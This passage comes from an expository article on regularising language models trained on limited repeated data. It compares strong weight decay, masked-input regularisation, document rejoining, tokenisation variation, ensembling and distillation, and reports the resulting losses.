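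Weight decay may not account for all of the ordinary model's improvement from 3.88 to 3.42, because Xu and colleagues also tuned its learning rate. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate both with and without strong weight decay, and still found that strong weight decay clearly helped. Their model with 300 million weights reached a loss of 3.57 with it, compared with about 3.75 for their best model of any size with the customary value.

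### What masking adds to strong weight decay

If masking and weight decay do the same job, masking should add nothing once weight decay is strong enough. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on two versions of each sequence, the original and a copy with up to half of its tokens masked. They call the method masked-input regularisation. The loss to minimise was

loss on the original + 0.4 · loss on the masked copy

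Both the masked and the unmasked models used tuned weight decay and 10% dropout. At 1.4 billion weights, masking lowered the average loss over five runs from 3.347 to 3.317, and it helped in every run. The gain was also about 0.03 at 664 million weights, but only about 0.006 at 72 million. Masking lowered the loss at all five model sizes when the training text was mostly computer code, although Xu and colleagues had chosen the masking settings on web text.

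They estimate that, for training sets of 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. For 100 million tokens, where they measured the drop from 3.347 to 3.317, the estimate is only 1.06 times. Both figures are for infinitely large models and depend on the curve used to extrapolate. At 200 million tokens, four curves gave values between 1.06 and 1.47.

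The most striking test improvement was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 55.3%. This gain is easy to overrate, since the model only went from slightly below the 50% expected from guessing to slightly above it.

Xu and colleagues use a simplified problem to explain why large models gain more. As in Shen and colleagues' artificial data, each example has a useful part and a part that only identifies it, such as a rare name. Masking sometimes hides the identifying part, so a model large enough to memorise every example from that part has to use the useful part instead. The problem assumes that the weight penalty stays the same as the model grows, so larger models are penalised less for memorising. Stronger weight decay for larger models would counteract this, which may be why the measured gains were small.

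### How much is left for augmentation?

In small models, masking seems to help mostly by making up for missing weight decay. It lowered the loss by 0.105 in the weakly regularised model of Chen and colleagues, but by only 0.003 in the strongly regularised model closest to it in size, the 140-million-weight model of Xu and colleagues. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two teams split text into tokens differently and masked it in different ways. Xu and colleagues also chose the amount of masking for their largest model, and another amount might suit a small one better. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that weight decay explains most of the gap.

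The other alterations still need the same test, which would mean repeating the experiment of Chen and colleagues with weight decay tuned separately for each one. Random replacement is also a form of noise, so much of its gain may disappear too. Reversal and offset prediction are more promising because they give the model different answers to predict, which weight decay can't do. Combining them gave a loss of 3.841, compared with 3.910 and 3.870 separately.

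Batch size raises a similar problem. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, studied an alteration that doesn't change a single word. Training programs join documents together and cut the result into sequences of equal length. Min shuffled and rejoined the documents in every epoch, so that each one appeared in new surroundings and the cuts fell in different places. With 1.5 billion weights and a billion tokens, the lowest losses were:

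| Treatment of the text in each epoch | Batches of 64 sequences | Batches of 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences, same order | 3.011 | 3.205 |
| Same sequences, new order | 2.977 | 3.124 |
| Documents rejoined | 2.971 | 3.064 |

Compared with only reordering the sequences, rejoining the documents lowered the loss by 0.060 with large batches and 0.006 with small ones. Min attributes the difference to small batches already restraining the model, because their gradients vary more from step to step. Min tuned the weight decay in every case, so the gain with large batches shows that altering the text can help even when weight decay is tuned. However, using a smaller batch helped more than rejoining the documents. Chen and colleagues used batches with four times as many tokens as Min's small ones, which may be another reason their plain model overfitted so badly.

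The effect of augmentation also depends on how often the text repeats. Chai and Xiong varied the way words split into tokens, so that "unhappy" might be one token in one epoch and two ("un" and "happy") in the next. In models with 45 million weights, this raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte of text after four epochs, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and by 0.154 after 16. Similarly, input noise in the regression example helped with 60 examples and did harm with 1,000. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so these gains may also shrink in a better-regularised model.

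### Ensembling as an alternative

Another way to improve predictions with more computation is to train several models on the same text and average their scores for each possible next token. The models in this ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text. Averaging cancels much of the variance these differences cause, but it can't remove errors that all the models make because they share a small training set. Augmentation could still help reduce these shared errors.

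Kim and colleagues estimated how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation:

| Method | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model, customary weight decay | 3.75 |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million weights | 3.34 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

They estimate that the first method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last. The lower three figures are extrapolations, but the ensembles they actually trained also did well. Three models with 300 million weights each beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model, and five models with 1.4 billion weights each gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. Baron and colleagues combined tuned weight decay with ensembling on 100 million tokens and reached a loss below 3.20, compared with 3.35 for an earlier recipe.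 However, they used about ten times as much computation.

Ensembling also seems to use extra computation better than masking does. When Kim and colleagues doubled the number of models in an ensemble, the gap between the loss and its limit roughly halved. Going from one model with 300 million weights to two would therefore lower the loss from 3.57 to about 3.46. Masked-input regularisation also requires about twice the computation per step, but its largest reduction in loss was about 0.03. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and amounts of text.

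An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one model, but a single model can gain most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight generate new text, then trained one model with 300 million weights on a mixture of this text and the original. That model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of its size trained on the original text alone.

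The method worked even with a single teacher the same size as the student, which reached about 3.43. It is close to augmentation because all the additional text derives from the same 200 million tokens, but it generates new sequences, whereas masking and reversal only alter existing ones.
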